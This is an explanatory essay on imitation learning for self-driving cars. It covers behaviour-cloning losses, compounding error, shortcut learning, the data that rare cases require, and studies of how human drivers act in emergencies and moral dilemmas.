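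Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, whose company sells engineered systems, point to Waymo as evidence that the bias can be small enough for safe driving. Waymo has since described a system trained end to end, which weakens the example, although that system still produces an explicit list of objects. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also argue that engineers should keep exact calculations wherever they exist, because people can understand and adjust them. Shalev-Shwartz had made the same point five years earlier in an interview with the newspaper Calcalist, saying that people can examine a formula but not the decision process of a deep network (Kabir, 2019, *Mobileye's Mathematical Approach is the Key to the Autonomous Vehicle Revolution*).

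The objection about missing variables applies more to some parts of driving than to others. A safe following distance depends on speeds, braking and response time, which engineers can list. Judging whether a person beside a parked van is about to step into the road depends on posture, gaze, the time of day and many other clues, and any list of them will leave something out.

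## How a network learns to drive from human demonstrations

Drivers passing a parked van respond to clues that nobody could list in full, and a car can record what they do. Engineers turn these recordings into a policy by behaviour cloning, which means training a network to reproduce the driver's action in each recorded situation. They call each recorded example a demonstration.

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) traces the method back to ALVINN, a neural network from 1988 that turned camera images directly into steering commands. NVIDIA's PilotNet did the same in 2016 with a deeper network and far more data. Later systems added a command such as "turn left" to the input, because a picture of a junction does not show where the passengers want to go.

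### The training objective

Training adjusts the network to make its outputs differ as little as possible, on average, from what the humans did. Rahmani and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised as

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ( π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ )

- N is the number of recorded examples.
- sᵢ is a recorded situation, and aᵢ is the action the human took in it.
- π_θ is the policy, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, or weights.
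- ℓ is the loss, which measures how far the policy's output is from the human's action.

For continuous outputs, such as a steering angle, ℓ is usually the squared error. If the network assigns probabilities to a list of options, ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the human chose.

With enough data, the squared error is smallest when the network's output for a given situation equals the average of the actions that drivers took in it. The cross-entropy is smallest when each option's probability equals the share of drivers who took it. If 70 of 100 drivers braked, the network with the lowest cross-entropy gives braking a probability of 70 per cent.

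No two recorded situations are identical, so the network estimates these quantities from similar situations. Training also determines which similarities affect the estimates. When a pedestrian is 12 m ahead and the oncoming lane is half hidden, for example, the output may depend mostly on how people braked behind stopped cars and steered around parked vans.

The formula has no term for harm, so a cloned policy, unlike a cost function, has no harm scores for ranking outcomes. If nearly all the recorded drivers braked in similar scenes, the policy brakes, even when the oncoming lane is plainly empty and a swerve would hurt nobody. The drivers presumably cared about harm, and their concern influences the network through their choices, but the recordings don't include the reasons for those choices.

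Tomov, Lee and colleagues at the self-driving company Motional note in *TreeIRL* (2025) that imitation leaves the rules of driving implicit in a network's weights. An engineer who wants the car to take less risk with motorcyclists therefore has to change the examples or the training, because no single number controls that risk. The engineer then has to test what else has changed in the car's driving.

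### Distance from the human driver

Distance from the human's path is a poor measure of danger. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with emergency braking. Suppose the recorded driver stopped half a metre short of a pedestrian. A trajectory ending 1 m further back is safe and one ending 1 m further forward hits the pedestrian, but both have the same squared error.

The loss can even penalise a harmless delay more than a collision. Suppose the recorded driver passed a parked van at 5 m/s. A car that waits three seconds longer and then passes at the same speed will be 15 m behind the recorded position, which gives a squared error of 225 at that moment. A car that passes on time but 0.3 m too close, and clips the van's mirror, has a squared error of 0.09, which is 2,500 times smaller.

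Shang and colleagues tested their network on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories from 0 to 100 for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The network scored 82.5 when trained on imitation alone and 88.8 when they added rule-based safety scores to the training. Human drivers scored 94.8. Most of the improvement came from staying on the drivable surface, where the score rose from 91.2 to 97.3. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 97.6 to 97.9, so the experiment is better evidence about small deviations at the edge of the road than about emergencies.

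Minimising average error also causes a problem because most recorded driving is uneventful. In *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, a study from General Motors in Israel, Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019) note that a network can have a low average loss on mostly straight driving and still do badly on bends and overtaking. They therefore trained only on the examples with the largest errors in each batch, a method borrowed from financial risk management. This focuses training on situations where the network imitates the human badly, but it still measures error as distance from what the human did. Training therefore gives no extra weight to a dangerous deviation of 30 cm if the network makes larger, harmless errors elsewhere.

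### Averages, lotteries and top scores

Drivers often respond to the same scene in different ways. Suppose there is an obstacle in the road, and half the drivers pass it 2 m to the left and half 2 m to the right. If the network outputs a sideways position x, its average squared error is

½ (x − 2)² + ½ (x + 2)² = x² + 4

The average squared error is smallest at x = 0, which is straight ahead into the obstacle. Passing on one side, as every recorded driver did, has an average error of 8, twice the error of hitting the obstacle. Glassner and colleagues use this case to explain why they stopped using squared error.

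Averaging would also spoil both manoeuvres in the street example. Suppose that 70 per cent of drivers brake at 8 m/s² and 30 per cent steer away with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s². The average command is to brake at 5.6 m/s² while steering with a sideways acceleration of 1.8 m/s². The car then moves only about 0.6 m sideways before it reaches the pedestrian, so it fails to avoid them and hits them at 34 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to 24 km/h.

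Averaging does less damage when the values in between are also safe. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found this for speed in CARLA, a driving simulator. The demonstrator was a program that drove at 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h, and a network trained on its positions produced speeds across the whole range. Approaching a green light that might change, the network slowed to about 20 km/h, a speed the demonstrator never chose.

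Jaeger and colleagues then had the network give each of the four speeds a probability. When the car always took the most probable speed, it had 1.25 collisions with other vehicles per kilometre. When it took the average of the four, weighted by probability, the rate fell to 0.83. As a side effect, averaging made the car slow down whenever the network was unsure. This helped because a speed between two others is still usable, but averaging two routes around an obstacle would steer the car into it.

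Many newer networks produce several trajectories or score a long list of them, which avoids averaging the demonstrated ones. This is still necessary when the network receives a navigation command. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of imitation from fixed recordings, notes that such commands specify which way to go at a junction but not which of several acceptable actions to take along the way. The network has to learn how those actions are distributed, and the software must then pick one.

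The car can pick an action at random according to the probabilities. In the street example, it would then brake in about 70 of 100 identical emergencies and swerve in the rest. An observer could predict very well how often the car would brake, but could hardly predict what it would do in a particular emergency. Engineers could replay the choice afterwards only if the car had stored its random numbers along with its sensor readings.

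The other way is to take the option with the highest score, so the car brakes every time as long as the network's estimate for braking stays at 70 per cent. The network calculates a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. With two options, probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent correspond to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 between the scores. If a change in the light or in the angle of the van shifts the gap by more than 0.85 towards swerving, the car swerves instead.

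Suppose such details make the gap vary between similar scenes with a standard deviation of 0.5. The car then swerves in about 5 of 100 scenes. If only 55 per cent of drivers brake, the average gap shrinks to 0.20, and the car swerves in about 34 of 100.

Like a hand-written planner, a cloned policy has a flip point. It lies where the network estimates that drivers would be evenly divided, and this point may be unrelated to the size of the harm.

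The length of the list also affects which manoeuvre the car chooses, because a long list can split one manoeuvre's probability among many similar trajectories. Shang and colleagues grouped recorded trajectories into 8,192 typical ones, and their car follows the most probable one. Suppose drivers brake in ten slightly different ways, each with a probability of 7 per cent, and swerve in two ways, each with a probability of 15 per cent. The most probable trajectory is then a swerve, although 70 per cent of drivers brake. Glassner and colleagues reduce this risk by having their network describe the possible trajectories as a few weighted, bell-shaped clusters. Their car follows the centre of the cluster with the greatest weight.

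### Small errors that grow

A cloned policy learns from situations that human drivers got into, but on the road it meets situations that result from its own driving. *Flow-ERD* (2026), a paper on simulated traffic, explains that the network receives the recorded past during training, but in use it receives a past that its own outputs helped to create. If the car drifts 20 cm towards the kerb, the recordings may contain few cars in that position, so the next output is less reliable and the drift may grow. Researchers call the mismatch between training and use covariate shift, and the resulting build-up of errors compounding error.

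In a simple model, a drive ten times as long can produce almost a hundred times as many bad decisions. Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking the car out of familiar situations, after which every decision is bad. The expected number of bad decisions is about 0.5 over 10 seconds, or 100 decisions, and about 48 over 100 seconds.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the general result in 2010. As *DriveMLP* (2026) restates it, the expert's performance exceeds the clone's by at most 2T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the clone's error per step in situations the expert reaches. This is the worst case, and the gap grows only in proportion to T if the car can correct each error promptly.

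*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes two early methods for teaching a network to recover from mistakes. NVIDIA added shifted and rotated camera views to PilotNet's training data so that the network would learn to correct its position. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). The network drives, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches, and engineers add these examples to the data and retrain the network.

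Asking an expert about every such situation is slow, and some newer methods, including *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), do without one. Its network drives in simulation from a recorded starting point and is allowed to drift. Training then pulls the network's predictions back towards what the recorded driver did next.

Compounding error was still a practical problem in late 2026. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six published driving models on 269 ordinary turns in simulators built from real recordings. When four of the models planned a turn from positions a human driver had reached, 86 to 95 per cent of their plans succeeded. When the same models drove the turns themselves, they passed 9 to 68 per cent, depending on the model and the simulator. In nine of ten failed turns the car hit no other vehicle, and it often left the road.

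In one of the simulators, Gao and colleagues started each turn from eight slightly different combinations of position, speed and heading. For most models, between 23 and 41 per cent of turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. The successful and failed drives looked alike until the car was inside the junction, where one car corrected a small error in its heading and the other did not, so the error grew. When the researchers rotated the car by 4° towards a model's weaker side as it entered the junction, models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect.

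DAgger considerably improved the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Gao and colleagues retrained 5 per cent of the model's weights. Training on human recordings raised its pass rate in one of three simulators from 19 to 51 per cent, and a further stage that included situations from the model's own driving raised it to 76 per cent. Without those situations, the pass rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower across the three simulators.

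An emergency manoeuvre quickly takes a car into situations where few recordings will show how to continue. In the street example, the swerving car is moving at about 16° to its lane when it passes the pedestrian, and it must then straighten before it meets the oncoming traffic. DAgger could supply the missing examples only if someone can say what the correct action is. A car that has drifted on a bend should return to its lane, but experts may disagree about what a car halfway across the line should do when a motorcyclist is approaching.

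### Copying the wrong cue

A network can also reproduce the recorded actions for the wrong reasons. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) repeats a classic example in which the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light reliably predicts braking in the next moment, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on. But a hazard caused both the braking and the light. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake, so it is no use for deciding when to start braking. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion.

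*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two common problems with learning from demonstrations. In the inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a network that receives the recent past learns to repeat its last action. Repeating the last action matches recorded driving very well. If a network outputs ten actions a second and the driver changes action once a minute, repetition is right 599 times out of 600 and wrong only when the driver does something new, such as starting to brake.

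Researchers disagree about the diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites earlier work that attributed such failures to covariate shift driven by feedback, not to causal confusion. The paper considers them a persistent hazard of imitation under either diagnosis, because each form has needed its own fix. The only general remedy it identifies is to ask an expert, as DAgger does, which is burdensome.

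Several of those fixes hide the misleading cue. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), ChauffeurNet, a driving network from 2019, randomly dropped the car's past motion from its input during training. PrimeNet also takes as input the prediction of a second model, which uses only a single frame and so has no past motion to copy.

More recent models still rely on past motion. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and outputs a trajectory. The model received one camera image and a text description of the car's motion over the past three seconds. Without the image, the average distance between its predictions and the human driver's recorded path rose only from 0.311 to 0.333 m, or 7.1 per cent.

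Removing the camera images mattered more when the model had to drive among simulated hazards, where its safety score fell by 14.6 per cent. In one scene with a stationary vehicle ahead, the model braked when it had the image but drove on without it. Even with the images, though, it collided in 77 per cent of the hazard scenarios, so its results are weak evidence of the extent to which better models depend on vision.

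*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence in Alpamayo-1.5, a more recent model from NVIDIA. They removed one input at a time from 120 clips that NVIDIA had marked as unusual, with roadworks or dense crowds. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned movement along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. Steering depended relatively more on the cameras.

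Cercola and colleagues also made a car ahead stop in 24 simulated scenes, so that the model had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed by about 2 m/s and still hit the stopped car in 13 of the scenes. When the researchers guided its output using the obstacle's exact position, it stopped in time in all 24, which shows that it was able to brake properly.

They tested two other models for comparison. One, Senna, chose to slow down or stop in 12 per cent of scenes, whether or not there was a hazard. The other, VaVAM, receives no separate speed reading, but it collided as often as Alpamayo-1.5 in the same scenes and left the road in most of its drives. Removing the misleading input is evidently not enough. The scenes were all simulated and the numbers are small, but the failure matters for the street example. In nearly all recordings, a car that has driven at a steady 50 km/h for several seconds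 continues at that speed. A policy with this fault will therefore brake late for the pedestrian, even if its cameras detect them at once.

Demonstrations can also omit the real reason for an action. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) examined this in the CARLA simulator, where the usual demonstrator is a program with access to the exact position of every road user. The program may brake for a pedestrian outside the network's view, which gives the network an example of braking with no visible cause. *LEAD* restricted the program to what the car's sensors could detect and made it more cautious in poor visibility. Networks trained on the new demonstrations scored 34 out of 100 on a test of long routes, up from 23, although the program itself drove no better. A human driver has less hidden information than the program, but may still brake for a siren that the cameras do not record.

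### Steering towards the route

Some shortcuts make a policy look better than it is. In the CARLA simulator, networks usually receive the route as a series of points in the middle of the lane, on average 30 m apart. Jaeger and colleagues investigated why cloned policies completed long routes there when compounding error should have driven them off the road. They forced cars out of their lane and found that the networks then steered straight for the nearest route point. Every demonstration passed through those points, so the networks could easily learn to aim at them, which brought the car back to the middle of the lane about every 30 m.

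Steering toward the next route point explained much of the good performance. Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of a network with route points and another with only commands such as "turn right". The version with route points completed 84 per cent of its routes on average, while the version with only commands completed 56 per cent. But when the next point lay beyond a bend, the version with route points steered straight toward it and cut across the oncoming lane.

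The network hit fixed objects partly because one step averaged its description of the scene, which discarded the positions of things in it. Jaeger and colleagues replaced that step with one that kept the positions, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated camera views to the training data reduced them to 0.10.

This did not remove the shortcut, which Nguyen and colleagues found two years later in a network that had the improved design. When the next point lay in a neighbouring lane, the car steered sharply towards it and ignored the traffic in between. The researchers gave the network three route points instead of one and fed them in earlier, together with the description of the scene. The score on long routes rose from 34 to 42, but the cars strayed from their routes more often because they no longer snapped back to the points after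 an error.

Such shortcuts are hard to find by watching a car drive well. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) look for them by moving, adding or removing objects in a planner's input and seeing how its output changes. They conclude that developers should put more effort into richer and less biased training data.

New data can also teach a new shortcut, as Gao and colleagues found when they tried to improve their retrained model. They pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the model to return. It then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new examples. Its ordinary turns did not improve in any of the three simulators and got worse in one.

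The model had learned to recover by following the route data more closely. One simulator supplies a route that runs several metres away from the lane at corners. Before the extra training, the model had driven 12 turns cleanly. Afterwards, it completed only 2 of them with that route and 11 with an accurate one. Predicting its steering at those corners would have required knowing how far the route was from the lane.

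## What human driving data show about emergencies and values

In a 2025 post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy wrote that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems". He argued that by training on human data, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what ...".

In the conference talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) explains this with the example of a puddle that a car can either drive through or go around by entering the oncoming lane. Engineers could write one rule against entering the oncoming lane and another against driving through puddles, but the rules would conflict. The right choice depends on whether a car is coming and how much of the lane is visible, because an oncoming car may be hidden. Elluswamy concludes that the software has to consider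 the whole scene at once and cannot work from independent rules.

The argument rests on five premises:

- Cars often have to weigh one value against another.
- Engineers cannot write down how to weigh them in every scene.
- Drivers' recorded actions express their values.
- A network trained on enough recordings learns those values and applies them in new scenes.
- Those are the values the car should have.

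If conflicts between norms count as value choices, cars face them often, because puddles, parked vans and cyclists all require small trade-offs. Forced-harm dilemmas are rare, as the engineers who dismiss them say.

The puddle is weaker evidence that engineers cannot write the trade-off down. A cost function could add penalties for hitting the puddle and crossing the line to the expected harm of a collision, and it could assume a higher risk of collision when less of the lane is visible. The hard part is setting such penalties for thousands of combinations and measuring everything they depend on. Elluswamy gives a better example of this difficulty. In one clip a Tesla waits for some chickens to cross, including a straggler, and in another it backs up and drives around some geese that are standing still. The difference lies partly in how the birds move their legs, and few engineers would want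 to write code to detect that.

Forced-harm dilemmas may be easier to codify. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) summarises some rules that a German government commission wrote for them in 2017. A car may not choose between victims by age, and people who create a traffic risk may not harm those who do not. Some people may disagree with these rules, but stating them takes only a few sentences. To apply the second rule, the car would still need to perceive who created the risk.

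### How many examples a rare case needs

A network can learn how drivers weigh two things only if its training data include scenes that involve that choice. Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's fleet can produce 500 years of driving a day, which must include many examples of drivers steering around puddles.

Forced-harm dilemmas may be too rare for even a fleet of that size to record enough of them. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, estimates how much training a rare case needs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's company, Mobileye, sells a rival system.

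The model is a small network that learns from one example at a time. Nine in ten examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, much as a driver may pass an obstacle on either side. Each of these examples shows only one of the two answers, chosen at random. The remaining examples are rare cases, each with a single correct answer.

Every time a rare case of probability p appears, it pushes the network's weights in the same useful direction. After T training steps it has appeared about pT times, so the total push, or signal, is proportional to pT. The common examples push the weights at random because their answers are coin tosses. Random pushes partly cancel out, so their sum grows only with √T. In a problem with d dimensions, they are also spread over many directions, and only about 1/√d of each push affects the rare case. The noise is therefore about √(T/d). The network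 learns the rare case reliably once the signal is at least as large as the noise:

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td) ≥ 1, which gives T ≥ 1/(d·p²)

By then the network has seen the rare case pT = 1/(d·p) times. For d = 1,000, the formula gives these values:

| Probability of the case | Training steps | Sightings of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10¹³ | 100,000 |

In this model, a case that is 100 times rarer needs 100 times as many examples, and so 10,000 times as many steps, because more noise builds up between one example and the next. A fixed number of examples, such as 1,000, is therefore not enough for every case.

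If every second of driving counts as one example, Tesla's fleet could supply 10⁹ examples in an hour and a half and 10¹³ in about 21 months. The probability of a near-crash with a pedestrian falls between the two probabilities in the table. *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) reports between 2.4 and 5.1 near-crashes with pedestrians or cyclists per million miles, depending on the drivers' age, counting only those in which the recorded driver was at fault. At an average of 30 mph, a million miles takes 120 million seconds, so four such events per million miles correspond to a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per second. At that probability, the formula requires roughly two months of the fleet's driving. If a motorcyclist is also approaching in one of every 100 such events, it requires more than 1,500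 years.

The analysis also covers a long tail of cases, in which the i-th most common case has a probability proportional to i^(−β). A smaller β puts more of the total probability in very rare cases. To reduce the total probability of unlearned cases to ε, the network needs at least about 1/(d·ε^(2β/(β−1))) steps. Cutting ε to a tenth multiplies this minimum by 10,000 if β is 2, and by ten billion if β is 1.25.

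These numbers show how quickly the difficulty grows, but they are poor forecasts for a real car. The network in the model has a single hidden layer, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do worse. The derivation also drops constant factors, which could change the results considerably, and nobody knows what value of d would suit a driving network.

The model also assumes that the correct answers to the rare cases are unrelated, so learning one does not help with another. Real emergencies, however, have much in common with ordinary driving. Training on millions of examples of cars braking for pedestrians at crossings helps a network respond when a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead. It helps less with choosing between the pedestrian and a motorcyclist, because ordinary braking seldom involves that choice.

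*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) reviews several ways to improve the odds that a network learns rare cases. One is oversampling, which means training the network on rare cases more often than they occur on the road. In the formula, raising a case's share of the training examples from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ reduces the required steps from 10¹³ to 10⁹. A large fleet helps because it can collect many different recordings of a rare case. With only a few recordings, oversampling repeats them, and the network may memorise their details.

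Developers can simulate as many new scenes as they want, but simulation does not produce the human response to them, so someone must supply the action for the network to copy. Pretraining, which means training a network on other images or text before it learns to drive, can help it recognise a fallen rider it has rarely seen on the road, but recognising the rider does not determine whom the car should endanger to avoid him.

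### What drivers do in real emergencies

The near-crash records come from SHRP 2, an American research programme that fitted cameras, radar and other sensors to volunteers' own cars. *Crashing Left vs. Right* (Friedrich, Elias and Hunter, 2017) reports that the programme covered about 3,500 drivers in six states and 35 million vehicle miles. In these records, a near-crash is an event in which someone avoided a crash by a rapid manoeuvre.

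In the 2,916 at-fault near-crashes that Seacrist and colleagues analysed, 73 per cent of drivers only braked and 23 per cent braked and steered. The odds that a driver had made an evasive manoeuvre were far higher in near-crashes than in crashes. That is partly true by definition, since an event without one would seldom count as a near-crash.

Many drivers do not react before a crash. Friedrich and colleagues looked at 164 crashes in which the other vehicle, animal or object was on the left or right of the car, and found that the driver showed no reaction in about a quarter of them. Contact with an animal was the most common type of conflict on both sides, so the records are better evidence about how drivers react than about how they choose between people.

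Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes*, examined what makes drivers steer, using 286 events in which a driver closed in on a slower or stopped vehicle. In 255 events the driver only braked, and in 31 the driver also steered into another lane. Video reviewers judged that 180 of the drivers had a feasible escape path, so at most about one in six of these used it. Braking was usually enough to avoid a crash, since only eight of the 286 events ended in one.

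The team trained a model to predict which drivers would steer. The model relied most on how close a collision was when the driver could first see the danger and when the driver reacted. It also relied on whether there was an open escape path, and on where the driver had been looking and for how long. Drivers whose last glance away from the road had lasted more than 1.3 seconds were more likely to brake without steering. These predictors describe the driver's attention and the time available, so they don't show whom the driver wanted to protect.

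Drivers sometimes brake even when steering would work better, according to earlier research summarised in *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior*, a study of simulated driving. When they do steer, they tend to swerve in the direction the obstacle is moving. If the pedestrian in the street example stepped out from the kerb and walked towards the oncoming lane, a driver with this tendency would swerve the same way, towards the motorcyclist.

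Recordings of that emergency would also include the driver's reaction time, which can be too long for the driver to brake at all. However many such recordings it had, a network trained to reproduce the driver's action at each moment would learn to continue at 50 km/h for most of a second, although the car's computer could start braking after 0.2 seconds.

### What people choose when they have time

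Researchers can safely stage forced-harm dilemmas in virtual reality. Bergmann and colleagues put 189 people, with an average age of 24, in a virtual car travelling at 36 km/h. People or other obstacles appeared on both available paths. Participants had four seconds to change lanes and could not brake, and the screen went black just before the collision.

Their choices were strikingly regular:

- In 95 per cent of trials with one person on one lane and two, four or six on the other, participants hit the one.
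- When they could save two people by driving into a chasm, 52 per cent did so. For groups of five to seven, the share rose to about 70 per cent.
- Around 90 per cent saved a child rather than an adult or an elderly person, and 72 per cent saved an adult rather than an elderly person.
- About 85 per cent drove onto the pavement and hit one person there to save two on the road. To save three or more, about 92 per cent did.

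If a network could learn from choices like these, it would acquire something close to a set of values. People differed most about sacrificing themselves. About 39 per cent always did so, 20 per cent never did, and 17 per cent did so only when the group was large enough. A network that copied the majority would follow a consistent policy that many participants rejected.

The setting probably encouraged this regularity. Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge that a virtual chasm does not trigger a real survival response, and that participants may have thought they were meant to count the people in each lane. The participants also had almost five times as long as the driver in the street example has before impact, and they lacked the option that real drivers choose most often.

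### Whether a reflex expresses a value

When people had less time to decide, fewer of them chose to hit one pedestrian instead of five. In *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*, Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020) gave 32 people in a driving simulator two seconds to act. Of those who faced five pedestrians on one side and one on the other, only 43 per cent hit the one, according to *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 papers by Pucci and Gagliardi (2025). The figure was 89 per cent in an earlier virtual-reality experiment that gave people about four seconds.

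The other drivers in Samuel and colleagues' experiment faced no dilemma, since one side of the crossing had five pedestrians and the other had none. Even so, only 62.5 per cent avoided the pedestrians. Nobody prefers hitting five people to hitting no one, so the rest must have had some other reason for what they did. The study found that drivers under time pressure glanced less at the two sides of the crossing, so some may not have seen that one was empty. The groups of drivers were small, but the result suggests a useful test. An action expresses concern for people only if the driver would have acted differently had the people been elsewhere.

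In *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, Pradhan, Jeong and Ross compared what people did with what they thought was right. Sixteen drivers in a simulator met a lorry that suddenly pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into their lane. The simulator had disabled their brakes, so they could only hit the lorry, swerve into barriers or swerve into the bus. Afterwards they watched a video of the scene and picked the most ethical response. Eleven picked one that spared the bus, but only seven had spared it while driving. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

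Half of the drivers did something other than what they later called most ethical. None of them described the event as an ethical choice, and Pradhan and colleagues could not tell whether they had noticed the bus. Fourteen of the 16 pressed the useless brake pedal. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, a later simulator study, likewise suggests that the low rates of harm-minimising choices in both experiments may be due to reflexes or too little time to take in the scene.

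However, one experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review indicates that what a person cares about can affect a quick reaction. Researchers prompted some of the 88 participants to think about caring for children before a virtual drive. When they had to decide fast, these participants hit the child in the simulation less often than the others did, but the difference disappeared when they had more time. Such an effect is hard to detect in ordinary driving recordings, which do not show what the driver was thinking about.

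The case for learning values from drivers is stronger when it rests on what they do before an emergency. People who slow down beside a parked van have time to think, and they give up a few seconds to protect someone they cannot see. Recordings of such caution are plentiful, and a network that learned it would face fewer dilemmas. Elluswamy shows a clip in which a Tesla brakes hard because the car ahead is turning unusually sharply, well before that car skids into a barrier. He credits training on rare events from the fleet. The clip supports his claim that networks can learn to anticipate danger, but the Tesla did not have to choose between victims.

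It is therefore plausible that drivers' actions express their values in norm conflicts, where they have a few seconds to choose between driving through a puddle and moving into an empty lane. Even then, drivers act partly out of habit, and the recordings do not distinguish habit from deliberate choice. In a forced-harm emergency, the recorded action mostly reflects reaction time, attention and a habit of braking.

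### Common habits and rare good driving

Copying drivers may be a mistake even when they act deliberately. In an account of a 2024 lecture by its chief executive and its technology chief, Mobileye objects that a network trained to imitate drivers may reproduce common but incorrect behaviour rather than rare but correct behaviour. Its example is the rolling stop, in which a driver slows at a stop sign without fully stopping.

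A car that always takes the most probable action makes this worse. If 70 of every 100 drivers roll through a certain stop sign and the network learns this rate exactly, the car rolls through every time. A fleet of such cars would break the rule more often than the drivers it learned from. Similarly, if 70 of every 100 drivers pass the parked van at 50 km/h and 30 slow to 40, the car always passes at 50.

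People's views about how others should drive differ from what they do themselves, though their own habits may also express values. Elluswamy could argue, for example, that drivers roll through stop signs because they think a full stop on an empty road is pointless. North Carolina State University (2025) reports on experiments that treat such everyday decisions as moral ones. The philosopher Veljko Dubljević, who worked on them, points out that crashes often stem from low-stakes choices such as a rolling stop or driving five miles an hour over the limit. His team wants to collect people's moral judgments of such choices to train cars, whereas Tesla relies on records of how people drive.

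People's conduct and judgment also differ in forced-harm dilemmas. Bergmann and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which people wanted others to use cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but would rather ride in one that protected them. Their own participants mostly saved children before adults and drove onto the pavement to save the larger group. The German commission rejects both choices as rules for cars, so a network that had learned those participants' values perfectly would break the commission's rules in almost every dilemma where they applied.

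Bergmann and colleagues propose adjusting intuitions and rules to each other until the two agree, with neither automatically taking priority. They take this method from the philosopher John Rawls. They see the start of such agreement on reducing the number of victims, but not on age, bystanders or self-sacrifice. The premise that drivers' values are the right ones for a car therefore needs a separate argument, which cannot come from recordings.

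### Choosing the data

Tesla trains its network on only some of what its drivers do. Elluswamy says most recordings are boring and collecting all of them would waste resources, so the company works hard to identify the interesting ones. Someone also has to decide whether to include clips of rolling stops in the training data. Such decisions affect what the car does, much as the weights in a cost function do.

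Suppose Tesla found 100 recordings of situations like the street example. The driver braked in 70 of them and swerved into the half-hidden lane in 30, and nobody was hurt in 15 of the braking clips and 25 of the swerving clips. The table shows what a network would learn under four ways of selecting from these invented recordings, if it matched the shares of braking and swerving in its training data and the car took the most probable action.

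| Selection | Braking examples | Swerving examples | Share braking | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every clip | 70 | 30 | 70% | Brake |
| Drop clips that cross the centre line | 70 | 0 | 100% | Brake |
| Keep clips in which nobody was hurt | 15 | 25 | 38% | Swerve |
| Keep every clip and count each swerve three times | 70 | 90 | 44% | Swerve |

Keeping only the clips in which nobody was hurt is a seriously flawed way to teach safe driving. Five of the 30 swerves (17 per cent) ended in injury, perhaps because a motorcyclist was behind the van. The hand-written planner without a lane charge brakes whenever the probability of such a collision exceeds 12.5 per cent, so it would brake here. The selection removes the five clips that show the danger and keeps the 25 in which drivers took the same risk and nobody was hurt. Training on near-crashes alone has the same flaw because it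 also leaves out the crashes.

Oversampling also changes how often a network predicts each action. Sarkar and colleagues duplicated their 29 steering events to make 232, because a model trained on so few might not have learned from them. This raised steering from about a tenth of the events to almost half. That was reasonable for finding out what distinguishes the drivers who steered, but a cloned policy trained on the same balanced set would greatly overestimate how often people steer.

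Copying can also mislead developers about how accurate a model is. Sarkar and colleagues' model predicted about 96 per cent of its test cases correctly, but the size of the test set suggests that the team copied events before separating the test cases from the training data. Copies of the same event could then appear in both sets, which would inflate the measured accuracy.

A rule for selecting data specifies exactly which clips to use, and anyone with access can check whether a company followed it. It specifies the car's behaviour less precisely. A network trained without any clips of cars crossing the centre line may still cross it in a new scene, because it combines what it learned from many other clips. Even so, a regulator who wants to know what a company told its cars to do in an emergency would learn more from these selection rules than from the network's weights.

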